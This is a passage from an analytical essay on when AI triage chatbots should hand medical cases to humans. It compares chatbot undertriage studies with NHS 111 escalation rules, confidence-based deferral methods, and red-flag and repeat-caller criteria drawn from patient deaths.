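An OpenAI spokesperson made the same objection to Medical Economics, saying that users of ChatGPT Health normally answer follow-up questions and that the product was then available to only a limited number of people. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued to their reviewers that the product would probably do no better in real use than in the test, because their vignettes were complete and well organised and real messages often are not. Both points are plausible, and only a test with real conversations could show which matters more.

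OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) presented results for GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model that was free to all users. Physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these with the models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in total. The new model missed red flags or referrals less often than older models or the physicians did, and it less often failed to ask for context it needed. These results are good evidence that written replies have improved, but they do not include an undertriage rate for emergencies or show what users did with the advice.

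An independent test of 15 chatbots found far less undertriage than the ChatGPT Health test, though in a different field. In late March 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues gave 112 psychiatric cases to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

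In 97% of the 786 errors, the chatbot's answer was too urgent. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, and got only about 20% of them right. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Each message contained every relevant fact, in about 560 words, so this study too leaves out the difficulty of getting the facts from a distressed person.

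### Which errors resemble those on the phone

In the psychiatric test, the chatbots behaved more like NHS Pathways than like the English clinicians. They rated most emergencies as urgent, but also many cases that could have waited. The GPT-5.2 baseline in the ALLMTS test showed the same pattern, as did ChatGPT Health with minor complaints. Such ratings are too high more often than too low. The English and American studies, in which reviewers mostly lowered the urgency, are therefore probably a better guide than the Dutch chest-pain study to what would happen if clinicians reviewed the chatbots' ratings.

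The missed emergencies are less similar. In the Dutch test with invented callers, staff made mistakes mainly because they never learned the crucial fact. The chatbots in these tests had the facts but gave them too little weight. ChatGPT Health told asthma patients that they could still speak in full sentences and were not using their neck muscles to breathe. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly, but chose the lower level because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. In both tests, the chatbots gave more weight to the absence of a textbook sign than to the signs that were present. Asking more questions would not correct this kind of error, but a rule about the signs that are present might.

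Clinicians on the phone can make this mistake too, but some chatbot errors have no obvious human equivalent. ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient who was thinking about suicide and had a method in mind, and the crisis message appeared in all 16 replies. It appeared in none when they added laboratory results and vital signs to the same case.

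Girish Nadkarni, a senior author on the study, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts support a weaker claim. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies about patients with a specific method and in 25 of 128 replies about the others. These shares are similar, so the alerts seem to have been erratic rather than inverted, which is still alarming in a safeguard meant for the patients at highest risk.

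An AI model also tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas the English clinicians varied so much that the same caller could get very different ratings depending on who rang back. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without guidelines ten times on the same 50 cases, it was right every time on 28 and wrong every time on 12. A caller who rings again may reach someone more cautious, but a user who resends a message to the same model will probably get the same mistake, as will anyone else who sends it. A developer who finds such an error can at least correct it for every user at once.

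This consistency applies only to identical messages. Two participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues described a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The telephone studies are therefore a good guide to measuring a chatbot's errors and a fair guide to how clinicians would respond to its caution. But they are a poor way to predict which emergencies it will miss, so developers have to test each model for that.

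### What the human can add

A test by Microsoft makes it harder to assume that a doctor is better at working out what is wrong, which is the usual reason for passing a case to one. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

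The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they were all generalists and had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. It also questions whether skill at diagnosing rare diseases carries over to common ones.

Triage is a different task from diagnosis, because most people who ask for advice have nothing serious, and the difficulty is finding the few who do. A published case also contains the facts needed for the diagnosis, whereas real users leave things out. Even so, the study weakens the third condition of the analogy, because it is no longer safe to assume that a doctor who has only the same facts as a good AI system will judge them better.

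A doctor in a clinic, however, can examine the patient and order tests, while a chatbot has to send the user to someone who can. In the ChatGPT Health test, the chatbot's replies for patients who could stay at home were right 66% of the time when it had objective data and 5% of the time when it didn't. Much of the value of an examination may therefore be in showing that a patient does not need urgent care.

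In emergencies, the results sometimes gave false reassurance. ChatGPT Health sent all 16 ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department when given only their symptoms, but only 11 of 16 when also given their laboratory results. In free text, however, the six models tested by Fraile Navarro and colleagues recognised the emergency more reliably with the results than without them.

The human may also have powers that the AI assistant lacks. A doctor can prescribe antibiotics or admit a patient to hospital, whereas most chatbots can only recommend these steps. This advantage depends on what the health service permits and has little to do with medical skill. NHS 111 advisors, for example, can send an ambulance although they have no clinical qualification. If a health service gave an AI assistant the same power, there would be less reason to involve a human in the most obvious emergencies, where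 delay does the most harm.

Accountability is a different kind of reason, because it does not make a decision more accurate. It means that someone has to explain the decision and answer for it if it was wrong. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". When OpenAI launched the wider service in July, it told users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. That leaves users responsible for decisions they may have taken to the chatbot because they could not make them themselves.

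Accountability doesn't require a clinician in every conversation. NHS England had to explain to a coroner how its headache pathway works, even though the questions came from software. An AI company could answer for its thresholds and missed handoffs in the same way. A clinician must be involved when someone has to take responsibility for an individual exception, such as keeping a dying patient at home despite symptoms that would normally call for an ambulance. But this works only if the clinician has time to consider the case, because a doctor who approves a long list of AI recommendations without looking into them adds very little safety.

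These reasons apply more strongly to some handoffs than to others. A clinic can examine the patient, treat them and take responsibility. A nurse who rings back can take responsibility and arrange care, but has no more physical evidence than the chatbot had. The nurse may also lower a rating that was right. The English clinicians gave low ratings to about one in six very ill patients. If the same share applied to a chatbot's handoffs, clinicians like these would lower the rating for about 16 of every 100 serious emergencies that the chatbot had correctly identified and passed to them.

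The benefit of a handoff (M in the threshold formula) depends on who receives the case, so an assistant needs a different threshold for each destination. When it has strong evidence of an emergency, it should send the user straight to an ambulance or an emergency department, because a call from a nurse would add delay and another chance of error. A nurse can help more when the user's account is confused or incomplete, because a skilled interviewer may obtain the missing fact that decides the case.

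## How a system can recognise that a case is beyond it

Choosing the right destination for a difficult case is no use if the system never notices that the case is difficult. It is tempting to reduce this to whether the system knows when it is unsure. But a case can be beyond a system for at least four reasons, and doubt about the answer is only one of them:

- The case is outside the system's remit. A mother asks 111 online about her three-year-old's cough. The website might well give the right advice, but the NHS sends all children under five to the phone line.
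- Information is missing. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, imagine a 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it reached its peak within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain, and the tool does not ask.
- The information conflicts or fits no category. A man says that his chest pain has gone, while his wife says in the background that he is grey and sweating. Another caller has dizziness, a stomach ache and a numb hand, and cannot say which is worst.
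- The system is unsure of its answer. A woman of 50 with an ache in her chest answers every question clearly, and her answers point about equally to a strained muscle and to her heart.

These cases need different responses. One more question could settle what to do about the headache, but the three-year-old is outside the website's remit, and more questions would not change that. The grey, sweating man needs somebody to look at him. The woman with the ache needs someone more skilled to assess her, or a test.

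A system can also be confident in its answer when it lacks important information. Everything the woman with the headache mentioned fits a tension headache, so a tool that checks only its confidence in that answer would not hand her case to a human.

### What a health advisor has to notice

The training for NHS Pathways turns these conditions into things that an advisor can notice during a call. In its letter to the coroner, NHS England describes a "complex call process" with several triggers. It does not sort them by cause, but they match the four conditions fairly well:

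| What the advisor notices | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Medicines, procedures or medical terms that complicate the triage | The case needs knowledge outside the advisor's role |
| Three "not sure" answers | Information is missing |
| No main symptom, or answers that are ambiguous or hard to interpret | The case conflicts or fits no pathway |
| A feeling of having reached the limit of one's knowledge | The advisor is unsure |

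NHS England sums up the principle as "If in doubt, shout." If any one of these applies, the advisor must either get immediate advice from a clinician or make an "Early Exit", which means leaving the questions unfinished and transferring the call to a clinician.

Most of these rules do not depend on how confident the advisor is in the answer. An advisor who is convinced that a caller has a stomach bug must still involve a clinician if the caller has replied "not sure" three times. Such a rule helps most when the advisor is confident but wrong, because an advisor who has doubts will probably ask for help anyway.

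A supervisor can also check afterwards whether an advisor followed such a rule. Services that use NHS Pathways audit calls every month. An auditor can count the "not sure" answers on a recording but cannot hear how confident the advisor felt.

An advisor's feeling of having reached their limit is an exception, since only the advisor can observe it. It can add a handoff, but an advisor who feels confident must still make any handoff that another rule requires.

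The rules still depend on the advisor accepting a vague reply as "not sure" instead of pressing the caller for a yes or no, and they cannot help when the relevant question is never asked. NHS England's letter does not explain why the limit is three or give figures for how often advisors follow the process.

A single "not sure" about one symptom can also matter more than three about others, so the software routes some of these answers separately. NHS Pathways release notes describe changes to where "not sure" leads when the question is about a septicaemic rash or unexplained bruising.

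### Answering only above a level of confidence

AI developers usually start from the system's confidence in its answers. In the simplest method, called the reject option, the system scores its confidence in each answer, gives the answer only if the score is above a chosen level, and hands off all other cases. Raising the level makes the answers it gives more reliable but reduces their number.

In an invented example, 1,000 people consult an assistant, and a nurse takes the handoffs. The last two columns show how many people in each group would get the wrong advice from each of them:

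| Kind of case | People | Assistant's confidence | Assistant wrong | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common problem, clearly described | 500 | High | 10 | 15 |
| Problem involving several medicines | 100 | Medium | 10 | 2 |
| Other everyday problem | 200 | Medium | 20 | 20 |
| Confused account | 100 | Low | 30 | 10 |
| Clear account of vague symptoms | 100 | Low | 30 | 35 |

If the assistant answers all 1,000 people, it gets 10% of them wrong. If it passes the low-confidence cases to the nurse, it answers 800 people and gets 5% of them wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is high, it gets 2% of them wrong but sends 500 people to the nurse. The best setting depends on how bad the errors are and how busy the nurse is, as in the threshold formula.

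Sivanathan and colleagues argue that in triage, a confidence score should measure confidence that the dangerous causes have been excluded, rather than confidence in the most likely diagnosis.

They cite a study of an AI system for primary care that used a cut-off of this kind. Its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases above the cut-off and 87.0% of those below it. Disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the cut-off, so the score did separate the cases. But most of the handoffs would not have changed the diagnosis, because the system and the clinician usually agreed below the cut-off too. The study included only patients with a single, fairly well-defined problem, which left out the ambiguous cases where a warning matters most.

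### Taking the human's errors into account

The reject option depends only on the assistant's errors. In the example, it sends the nurse 100 people with vague symptoms, but she is slightly less accurate than the assistant in these cases. It leaves the assistant with 100 people who take several medicines, although the nurse would be right about nearly all of them.

Learning to defer is a method that corrects this. Developers train the system on the human's past decisions as well as on its own, so that it estimates who is more likely to be wrong about a given case. It hands the case off when

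assistant's chance of error > human's chance of error + cost of the handoff

with the cost expressed in the same units as the errors. With room for 200 handoffs, the system would send the nurse the people with several medicines and those with confused accounts:

| Policy | Handoffs | Wrong advice in total |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Reject option, low confidence only | 200 | 85 |
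| Learning to defer | 200 | 72 |
| Nurse answers everyone | 1,000 | 82 |

Learning to defer does better than the reject option with the same number of handoffs, and better than handing off everyone. The example treats all errors as equally bad, whereas a real system would give more weight to missed emergencies.

It is hard to find out how often the human is wrong about each kind of case, because that requires many decisions by the same staff on comparable cases and a reference standard for each case. The English clinicians who reassessed NHS 111 calls differed so much that a model of the average clinician would describe few of them well. A nurse's errors may also change with the hour and the length of the queue, so a system trained on quiet afternoons could make poor handoffs at night.

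### Confidence during dangerous mistakes

Neither method works if the system's score is as high when it is dangerously wrong as when it is right. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested this with eleven language models. They used records of emergency-department visits to generate conversations in which one model played the triage clinician and another played the patient. Each of the eleven models then read the finished conversations and divided its confidence among five levels of urgency, where level 1 is the most urgent.

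The researchers defined severe undertriage as choosing level 4 or 5 for a patient whom the hospital had recorded as level 1 or 2. Most models that made enough of these errors for a comparison were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. For those models, a confidence cut-off would let through many of the errors it was supposed to stop.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they severely undertriaged a case than when they were right. This suggests that confidence has become a more useful signal in the strongest models, but it does not show that a confidence cut-off would work, because the comparison is between averages and individual errors can still have high scores. The two models also made fewer large errors than several of the others, so their averages for these errors probably rest on fewer cases.

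GPT-5.6 rated 37% of patients too low and Claude Fable 5 rated 41% too low. Most of these errors did not meet the definition of severe. Similar rates should not be expected in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many urgent cases, and nearly half the patients were at level 1 or 2. The reference standard was the level hospital staff had recorded, which can also be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also let the models conduct the interview. After ten questions, the models had obtained 58% to 68% of the facts the simulated patient could have reported, and 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medicines. Many of the missing facts would not have changed the urgency. But a model can end an interview with much of the history missing, and a high score for its answer would not reveal this.

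### Deciding on the strength of the first complaint

A system that lacks information could wait for more. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so. The researchers stopped conversations between a triage nurse and a patient at five points and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for an urgency level each time. The first stop came after four turns, when the patient had explained the main complaint. Models had generated 425 of the conversations, and emergency clinicians had written another 50.

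The researchers measured how well the models agreed with the correct level, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the models saw a complete written record, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and did not improve significantly as they read further. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not help the larger models.

Srirag and colleagues deleted different passages of the conversation to find out which part determined the answer. Deleting the opening exchange changed agreement by up to 0.21, and the effect persisted to the end. Deleting later passages made almost no difference. The models could list relevant symptoms from those passages when asked, so they had the information but hardly used it. The four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect even assigned less probability to the correct level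 as the conversation went on.

In another version of the test, the models could give a level or wait at each point. Most models usually decided a quarter or halfway through the rest of the conversation, while three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at the moment they decided, and the best model scored 0.295.

Clinicians rarely agree so closely in triage studies, which suggests that these conversations were clearer than real ones. That makes the models' early decisions more worrying, because the evidence they needed was still to come. Allowing the system to wait is therefore not enough, and a developer may have to prevent it from giving a triage level until the user has answered certain questions.

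### Offering the model a way to decline

Developers can also tell a model that it may decline to answer. In another study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, researchers simulated 1,000 consultations about headaches and removed more and more of the history. The models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when they had the full history, and in only 13.8% when they had a fifth of it. They also did not consider a wider range of causes when they had less of the history.

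When doctors marked answers to clinical questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they declined to judge more often as the questions became harder. The two models whose marks came closest to the doctors' never declined. A model can therefore agree well with doctors overall and still never flag a case that it should pass to a doctor.

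How often a model declines also depends on details unrelated to the patient. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, declined 22% of medical questions when given only instructions, but 1% when the prompt also included a few examples. Some of that drop makes sense, because the examples raised its accuracy from 37% to 62%. But even with the examples, it got more than a third of the questions wrong and declined almost none.

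Medical models also declined less often when the option to decline was worded with less authority, according to *CLEAR* (2026). Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. Many of the models in these tests are small or old, and the newest ones may decline more sensibly. Developers should still test the exact prompt that users will get, and retest it after every change, because a harmless-looking edit could remove most of the handoffs.

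Models sometimes leave the level of urgency open when they can answer in their own words. In their study of two Gemma models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a "deferred" category for replies that made the urgency depend on information the patient had yet to give. One such reply, to a user with symptoms of high blood pressure, recommended the emergency department, a clinic visit within a day or a routine appointment, depending on the user's blood pressure reading. An ordinary triage test would have forced this reply into a single level. An assistant that uses such replies to trigger a handoff needs to record that the case is still open and detect when the user never comes back with the reading.

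### No matching category, or two models that disagree

Some warning signs do not require the model to judge its own answer. If an assistant must match each case to a guideline, a case that matches none is easy to detect. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes an AI system that selects a flowchart based on the user's opening message. When that message was confusing, the system sometimes reported that no flowchart was available. A developer could use that report to trigger a handoff.

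In other cases the system chose a different flowchart from the intended one without any sign of trouble. A man with a dark, irregular and growing mole got the flowchart for raised spots and lumps instead of the one for general skin problems. When flowcharts overlap, a case can seem to fit the wrong one well.

ALLMTS, the system that applies the nurses' guidelines, had the same weakness when Janiszewski and colleagues tried it on less detailed cases from other researchers. In one set, more than half of its errors were cases where it never answered "yes" to a guideline question and so assigned no urgency. A service could send all of these cases to a nurse. In the other set, most errors were wrong urgency levels that looked like ordinary answers.

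A system could also ask two models and hand off the case if they disagree. Zhou and Li tested this on 300 messages that patients had written to an online medical service (*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, 2026). The models classified each message as needing self-care, a routine visit, an urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. The five pairs tested were made up of small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

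The pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time, but this varied widely with the answer:

| Answer on which both models agreed | Share correct, range over five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine visit | 54–63% |
| Urgent review | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

Zhou and Li conclude that agreement on self-care is fairly reliable but agreement on urgent review is not. The self-care result matters much more for deciding which cases to keep, because an assistant would pass on the urgent cases anyway, and the published figures imply that most of the wrong "urgent" ratings overstated the urgency.

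Suppose a service closed only the messages that both models in a pair rated as self-care. The most reliable pair would have closed 47 of the 300 messages and been right about 46. The pair that agreed on self-care most often would have closed 75 and been right about 68. None of the wrongly closed messages was an emergency, though the test included only 26 emergencies. But even the second pair would have sent more than half of the 144 harmless messages to a human. No clinician checked the correct answers, so the service would need a stricter test before it relied on such a rule.

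Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the models make the same mistakes. In the study by Srirag and colleagues, the six models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, so a second model would often have confirmed the first one's error. Asking the same model again is even less likely to help, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The more two models fail on different cases, the more useful they are as a check on each other, and a developer can measure this before choosing a pair.

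### When silence means no

The case of the woman with the headache shows why a system also needs a rule for facts nobody has mentioned. ALLMTS treats anything missing from the nurse's note as absent. An NHS advisor can record "not sure", and after enough of these answers the call goes to a clinician. Each rule is reasonable in different circumstances.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how often the first rule can miss a warning sign. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who report a headache had one that came on within seconds, and 3 of those 5 would mention this without being asked. Of the 97 people who don't mention it, 2 have the warning sign, or about 2%. Treating silence as "no" assumes that none of them do. If only 1 of the 5 would mention it, about 4% of the people who don't mention it have the warning sign.

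If a nurse has asked all 100 people and written down every "yes", a missing answer means "no". Treating missing answers as "no" is therefore safe for complete notes by a trained person who has asked the relevant questions, but unsafe for a user's opening message or a note by someone who skipped questions.

An unanswered question can also be harmless because the answer would not change the result. In ALLMTS, the most urgent "yes" decides the outcome, so a user who has already given an answer that calls for an ambulance need not answer the rest. If the answers so far point to an appointment tomorrow, only the unanswered questions about more urgent problems matter. If they point to self-care, every unanswered question about a problem that needs more than self-care matters. Treating silence as "no" is therefore most dangerous in the cases that the assistant is about to handle without a human.

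The "not sure" rule works only if the system has asked the question, records "not sure" separately from "no", and has a person available to take the handoff. If the system counted every unmentioned fact as "not sure", almost every opening message would exceed the limit of three, and it would hand off nearly everyone.

An assistant can combine the two rules. Before closing a case, it asks every remaining question whose answer could make the case more urgent. A "yes" raises the urgency, a "no" settles the question, and a "not sure" counts towards a handoff or, for the most dangerous symptoms, triggers one immediately. The planned version of ALLMTS with an "unknown" answer would allow something similar.

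It is safer to take questions about dangerous causes from a protocol than to let the model choose them, because a model that has settled on a tension headache may not ask how suddenly the pain began. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI systems that conducted a systematic interview produced better lists of possible causes than systems that let the user lead. But they also cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%.

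## Which warning signs should trigger a handoff

The NHS rule that three "not sure" answers send a call to a clinician is an example of an escalation criterion, a condition stated in advance that triggers a handoff. Other criteria depend on particular symptoms, repeated calls, the caller's worry or a score. Three questions help to judge any of them:

- How many of the serious cases does it catch?
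- How many unneeded handoffs does it cause?
- Would different people, or the same system on different days, apply it in the same way?

Several of the criteria below came out of an investigation into a death. Such an investigation can show that a rule would have applied to one patient, but not how many other serious cases the rule would catch or how many people with harmless problems it would send to a doctor, because the investigators did not look at those people.

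### Red flags and the death of William Mead

A red flag is a symptom or fact that by itself calls for urgent care or a handoff, such as a rash that does not fade under pressure. Red flags are easy to apply consistently because each can be checked with a yes-or-no question, but a list of them includes only the signs someone thought to add.

William Mead died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014, aged 12 months, of septicaemia after a long chest infection. GPs had seen him six times in the months before. His mother rang NHS 111, and an out-of-hours doctor spoke to the family by phone the night before he died. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told the House of Commons that this doctor had thought William could wait until morning because he was sleeping peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

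NHS England's investigators concluded that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis", the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* gives a sudden drop in temperature as an example. A parent could easily mistake that for recovery and not mention it. The investigators were making a judgement after one death, not reporting a measured share of sepsis cases detected.

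In its response, NHS England (2016) announced changes to the software from May of that year:

- For babies and toddlers, the relevant pathways gained a question about whether the child was severely ill and had cold hands or feet.
- If a baby under one was cool, cold or clammy, even without other symptoms, the advice could be no less urgent than going to an emergency department within an hour.
- For children aged one to five, advisors got better guidance on the question about confusion, and a "yes" led to urgent primary care within two hours at the latest.

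William was already one year old, so the strictest of these rules would not have covered him, but the question about cold hands and feet might have. The changes drew on a review of recent incidents involving sepsis in young children and early discussions in an expert group. NHS England planned to test them before introducing them, but its response gives no estimate of how many cases of sepsis they would catch or how many healthy babies they would send to hospital.

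Adding warning signs to the list after each death has its limits. Gisela Stuart, who as a minister had set up NHS Direct, the nurse-led phone service that 111 replaced, told the Commons that a meningitis case had prompted one of NHS Direct's first algorithm reviews. She warned that looking at the algorithms again would not be enough. Each new warning sign also adds a question to the call. In the same debate, Hunt promised algorithms that were more sensitive to sepsis and complained that callers faced "a barrage of questions".

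Some warning signs do not fit on a list. The investigators thought a medically trained person would have recognised William's cries in the background as a reason for concern. A protocol can include a question about whether a child's cry sounds unusual, but then the parent has to judge it. In a case HSSIB describes, a hospital had sent a boy called Mohammad home with a suspected lung infection. When his mother rang the ward four hours later about a rash, the nurse herself could hear a high-pitched, continual cry.

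A list of symptoms also leaves out what happened before the call. According to Healthcare Leader, the out-of-hours doctor could not see the details of William's visits to his GP practice since October. Sarah Wollaston, an MP and doctor, told the Commons that the number of consultations would have been a clear red flag.

### A third call within four days

Penny Campbell, a 41-year-old journalist, developed septicaemia after an injection for haemorrhoids in March 2005. She had six telephone consultations and two face-to-face appointments over a four-day bank holiday weekend. *Doctors failed to spot fatal illness bug* (Frith, 2006) reports that the doctors, most of whom worked for the London out-of-hours service Camidoc, offered explanations including flu, a viral infection and food poisoning. According to The Independent, the coroner ruled that their failure to recognise her symptoms had contributed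 to her death.

The doctors relied on handwritten notes. *System failure* (Barr, 2006) pointed out after the inquest that an electronic record could have alerted them to her earlier consultations. An independent inquiry later found that Camidoc had kept its notes but had great difficulty retrieving them, and concluded that the paper system was a direct factor in her death (Digital Health, *Paper records a 'direct factor' in patient's death*, 2007). Flu may have been a reasonable guess on the first call, but by the eighth consultation the repeated contact was itself a reason to doubt it.

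In England, anyone who contacts NHS 111 for the third time within 96 hours should now be passed to a clinician, unless the assessment calls for something more urgent. NHS Digital's *What is the Repeat Caller Service?* explains how the software finds these callers. At the start of each call, it searches a national store of reports from the previous 96 hours, using the patient's NHS number if the service has verified it. Otherwise it compares the first name, last name, date of birth, gender and postcode. If at least four of the five details match two earlier calls, the software confirms a repeat caller and supplies the earlier reports. If only three match, it withholds the reports because they may belong to someone else, and prompts the advisor to ask whether the caller has rung before. If a service has switched off the search, its advisors must ask every caller that question.

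This rule is more consistent than most criteria because counting calls takes no clinical judgement. NHS Digital gives no figures for the serious cases the rule catches or the clinicians' time it uses, so how well it does on the other two questions is unknown.

There is some evidence that waiting for a third call before handing off is too late. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) analyses in depth the calls about 19 patients to Copenhagen's medical helpline. The helpline had offered these patients no visit, appointment or admission, but they rang for an ambulance within two hours and ended up in hospital. The helpline received two or more calls about ten of them, so a second-call rule would have applied to those ten. A third-call rule would have applied to only two, one of them a 75-year-old woman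 with abdominal pain who was having a heart attack. The study does not show how many people with harmless problems also ring twice, so we don't know how many unnecessary handoffs a second-call rule would cause.

Some services already act on the second call about a patient. Primary Care 24, an English out-of-hours provider, traces its procedure, *Repeat Out-of-Hours Calls About the Same Patient in a Short Time Period* (2020), to the Campbell inquiry. If the second call comes in the same out-of-hours period as the first, or in the next one, the clinician must read the notes of the earlier call and should normally offer to see the patient. A clinician who decides not to offer this must record why.

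The requirement to read the notes matters most. Everyone Campbell consulted was a doctor, and two of them saw her in person, so a rule that only sends repeat callers to a clinician would have changed nothing for her. Ali, one of the men who died of Covid-19 after ringing 111, called three times in four days, and a clinician assessed him each time. A repeat call is useful as a trigger only if whoever takes the handoff knows about the earlier calls and treats them as a reason to doubt the earlier advice.

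When the English rule on repeat calls was new, it required a GP appointment within the hour or an assessment for an ambulance, and GPs objected. Peter Holden, who led on NHS 111 for the GP committee of the doctors' union, called it "a waste of time" in Pulse's *Frequent NHS 111 callers will be given priority GP appointments*, and said there should be proper triage in the first place. He had a point about wasted time, since people also ring again because they are anxious or cannot reach their own doctor. But even good triage is sometimes wrong, and a repeat call is one of the few signs of a mistake that a service gets without looking for it.

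The 96-hour rule also misses people. The software counts only completed calls to 111, so it would not count William's GP visits, a hospital appointment, or a call from someone who gave up in the queue. The service deletes its reports after 96 hours, so it cannot detect an illness that leads someone to call every two weeks.

Jess's Rule covers illnesses that develop more slowly. It is named after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer in 2020 at the age of 27. *Jess's Rule* (2025), from England's Department of Health and Social Care, sums it up as "Three strikes and we rethink". GP teams should re-evaluate a case when a patient has come three times with the same or escalating symptoms or concerns and the treatment plan is not working. The rule has no time limit, but two GPs could disagree about whether a patient's tiredness in May and back pain in July are the same problem. Under the rule, GPs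 rethink the case rather than hand it off, and the rule too is based on a death rather than on measured accuracy.

An AI assistant without memory across conversations is in the same position as Campbell's doctors. If someone asks about a fever on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, the assistant treats each conversation as the first and may sensibly recommend rest and fluids each time. Memory would help, but the assistant would still have no record of what the user had asked another chatbot or a pharmacist, and it could confuse two children whose parent uses one account. The assistant can also use the NHS software's fallback, which needs no memory, and ask whether the user has already sought help for this problem, and from whom. NHS England considered a similar opening question for 111 after William's death.

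### How worried the caller is

Protocols consist mostly of questions about symptoms, and some callers' descriptions do not fit those questions. In the Copenhagen study of undertriaged calls, an elderly woman with severe abdominal pain compared it to kidney stones she had had. Her breathing was audibly affected, but the call-handler suggested paracetamol and rest, and she later rang for an ambulance. A man whose severe abdominal pain was caused by a gallstone wondered whether he had just eaten too much. Most of the calls met a standard for good communication, so rudeness or carelessness explains only some of the errors. The researchers did not analyse correctly triaged calls for comparison, so they could not show that unusual descriptions raise the risk of undertriage.

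A caller who plays down the symptoms might still admit to being worried. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (2020), Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues asked callers to the same helpline to rate their worry from 1 to 5 while they waited in the queue. Of 11,338 callers, 581 were admitted to hospital within 48 hours of the call and stayed at least a day. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the reason for calling, callers who chose 5 had about three times the odds of admission of those who chose 1.

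The association is clear, but a rating of 5 would be a weak trigger for a handoff. Only 170 of the 581 admitted patients came from calls with that rating, so a rule based on it would have missed 71% of them. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity because they did not think their design allowed it, so the 71% is only a rough guide.

Worry was also a poor guide to the calls that mattered most. Gren, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, looked at the 2,857 calls in this group about ill children. Fifty-five of the children later spent at least a day in hospital, and the helpline had given 13 of them telephone advice only. Of those 13 children's parents, just three had rated their worry as 4 or 5, and five had rated it as 1 or 2. Parents who weren't very worried seemed to call early in the illness, before the child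 looked very ill, so some of these children may not have needed a handoff yet. Safety-netting would have helped them more than a worry score.

A caller's worry is harder to mishear when it is given as a number than when call-handlers have to sense it, although people may still use the scale differently. Five of the parents whose children went to hospital spoke with an accent, and most of them were very worried. Call-handlers interrupted or ignored these parents more often and asked them fewer questions about the child's condition.

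Collecting callers' worry ratings is not enough, however. *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 11,413 calls in which call-handlers saw the rating on their screen in half of the calls. They referred 53.6% of callers to face-to-face care when the rating was displayed and 52.5% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. In interviews, some call-handlers said they had overlooked the rating among everything else on the screen. Others did not trust it or thought their own intuition was as good. The researchers had told them to use the rating at their discretion, so a high rating did not require escalation. Nobody has tested what happens when a high rating requires a particular response.

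Listening for concern is even less useful. Wouters, Zwart and colleagues (2021), in *Gender-stratified analyses of symptoms associated with acute coronary syndrome in telephone triage*, studied recordings of Dutch calls about chest discomfort. Among calls with information about concern, the caller expressed it in 88 of the 91 where the patient had a heart attack or unstable angina, and in 730 of the 831 others. Handing off every caller who expressed concern would mean handing off about 89% of these calls.

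### When someone else makes the call

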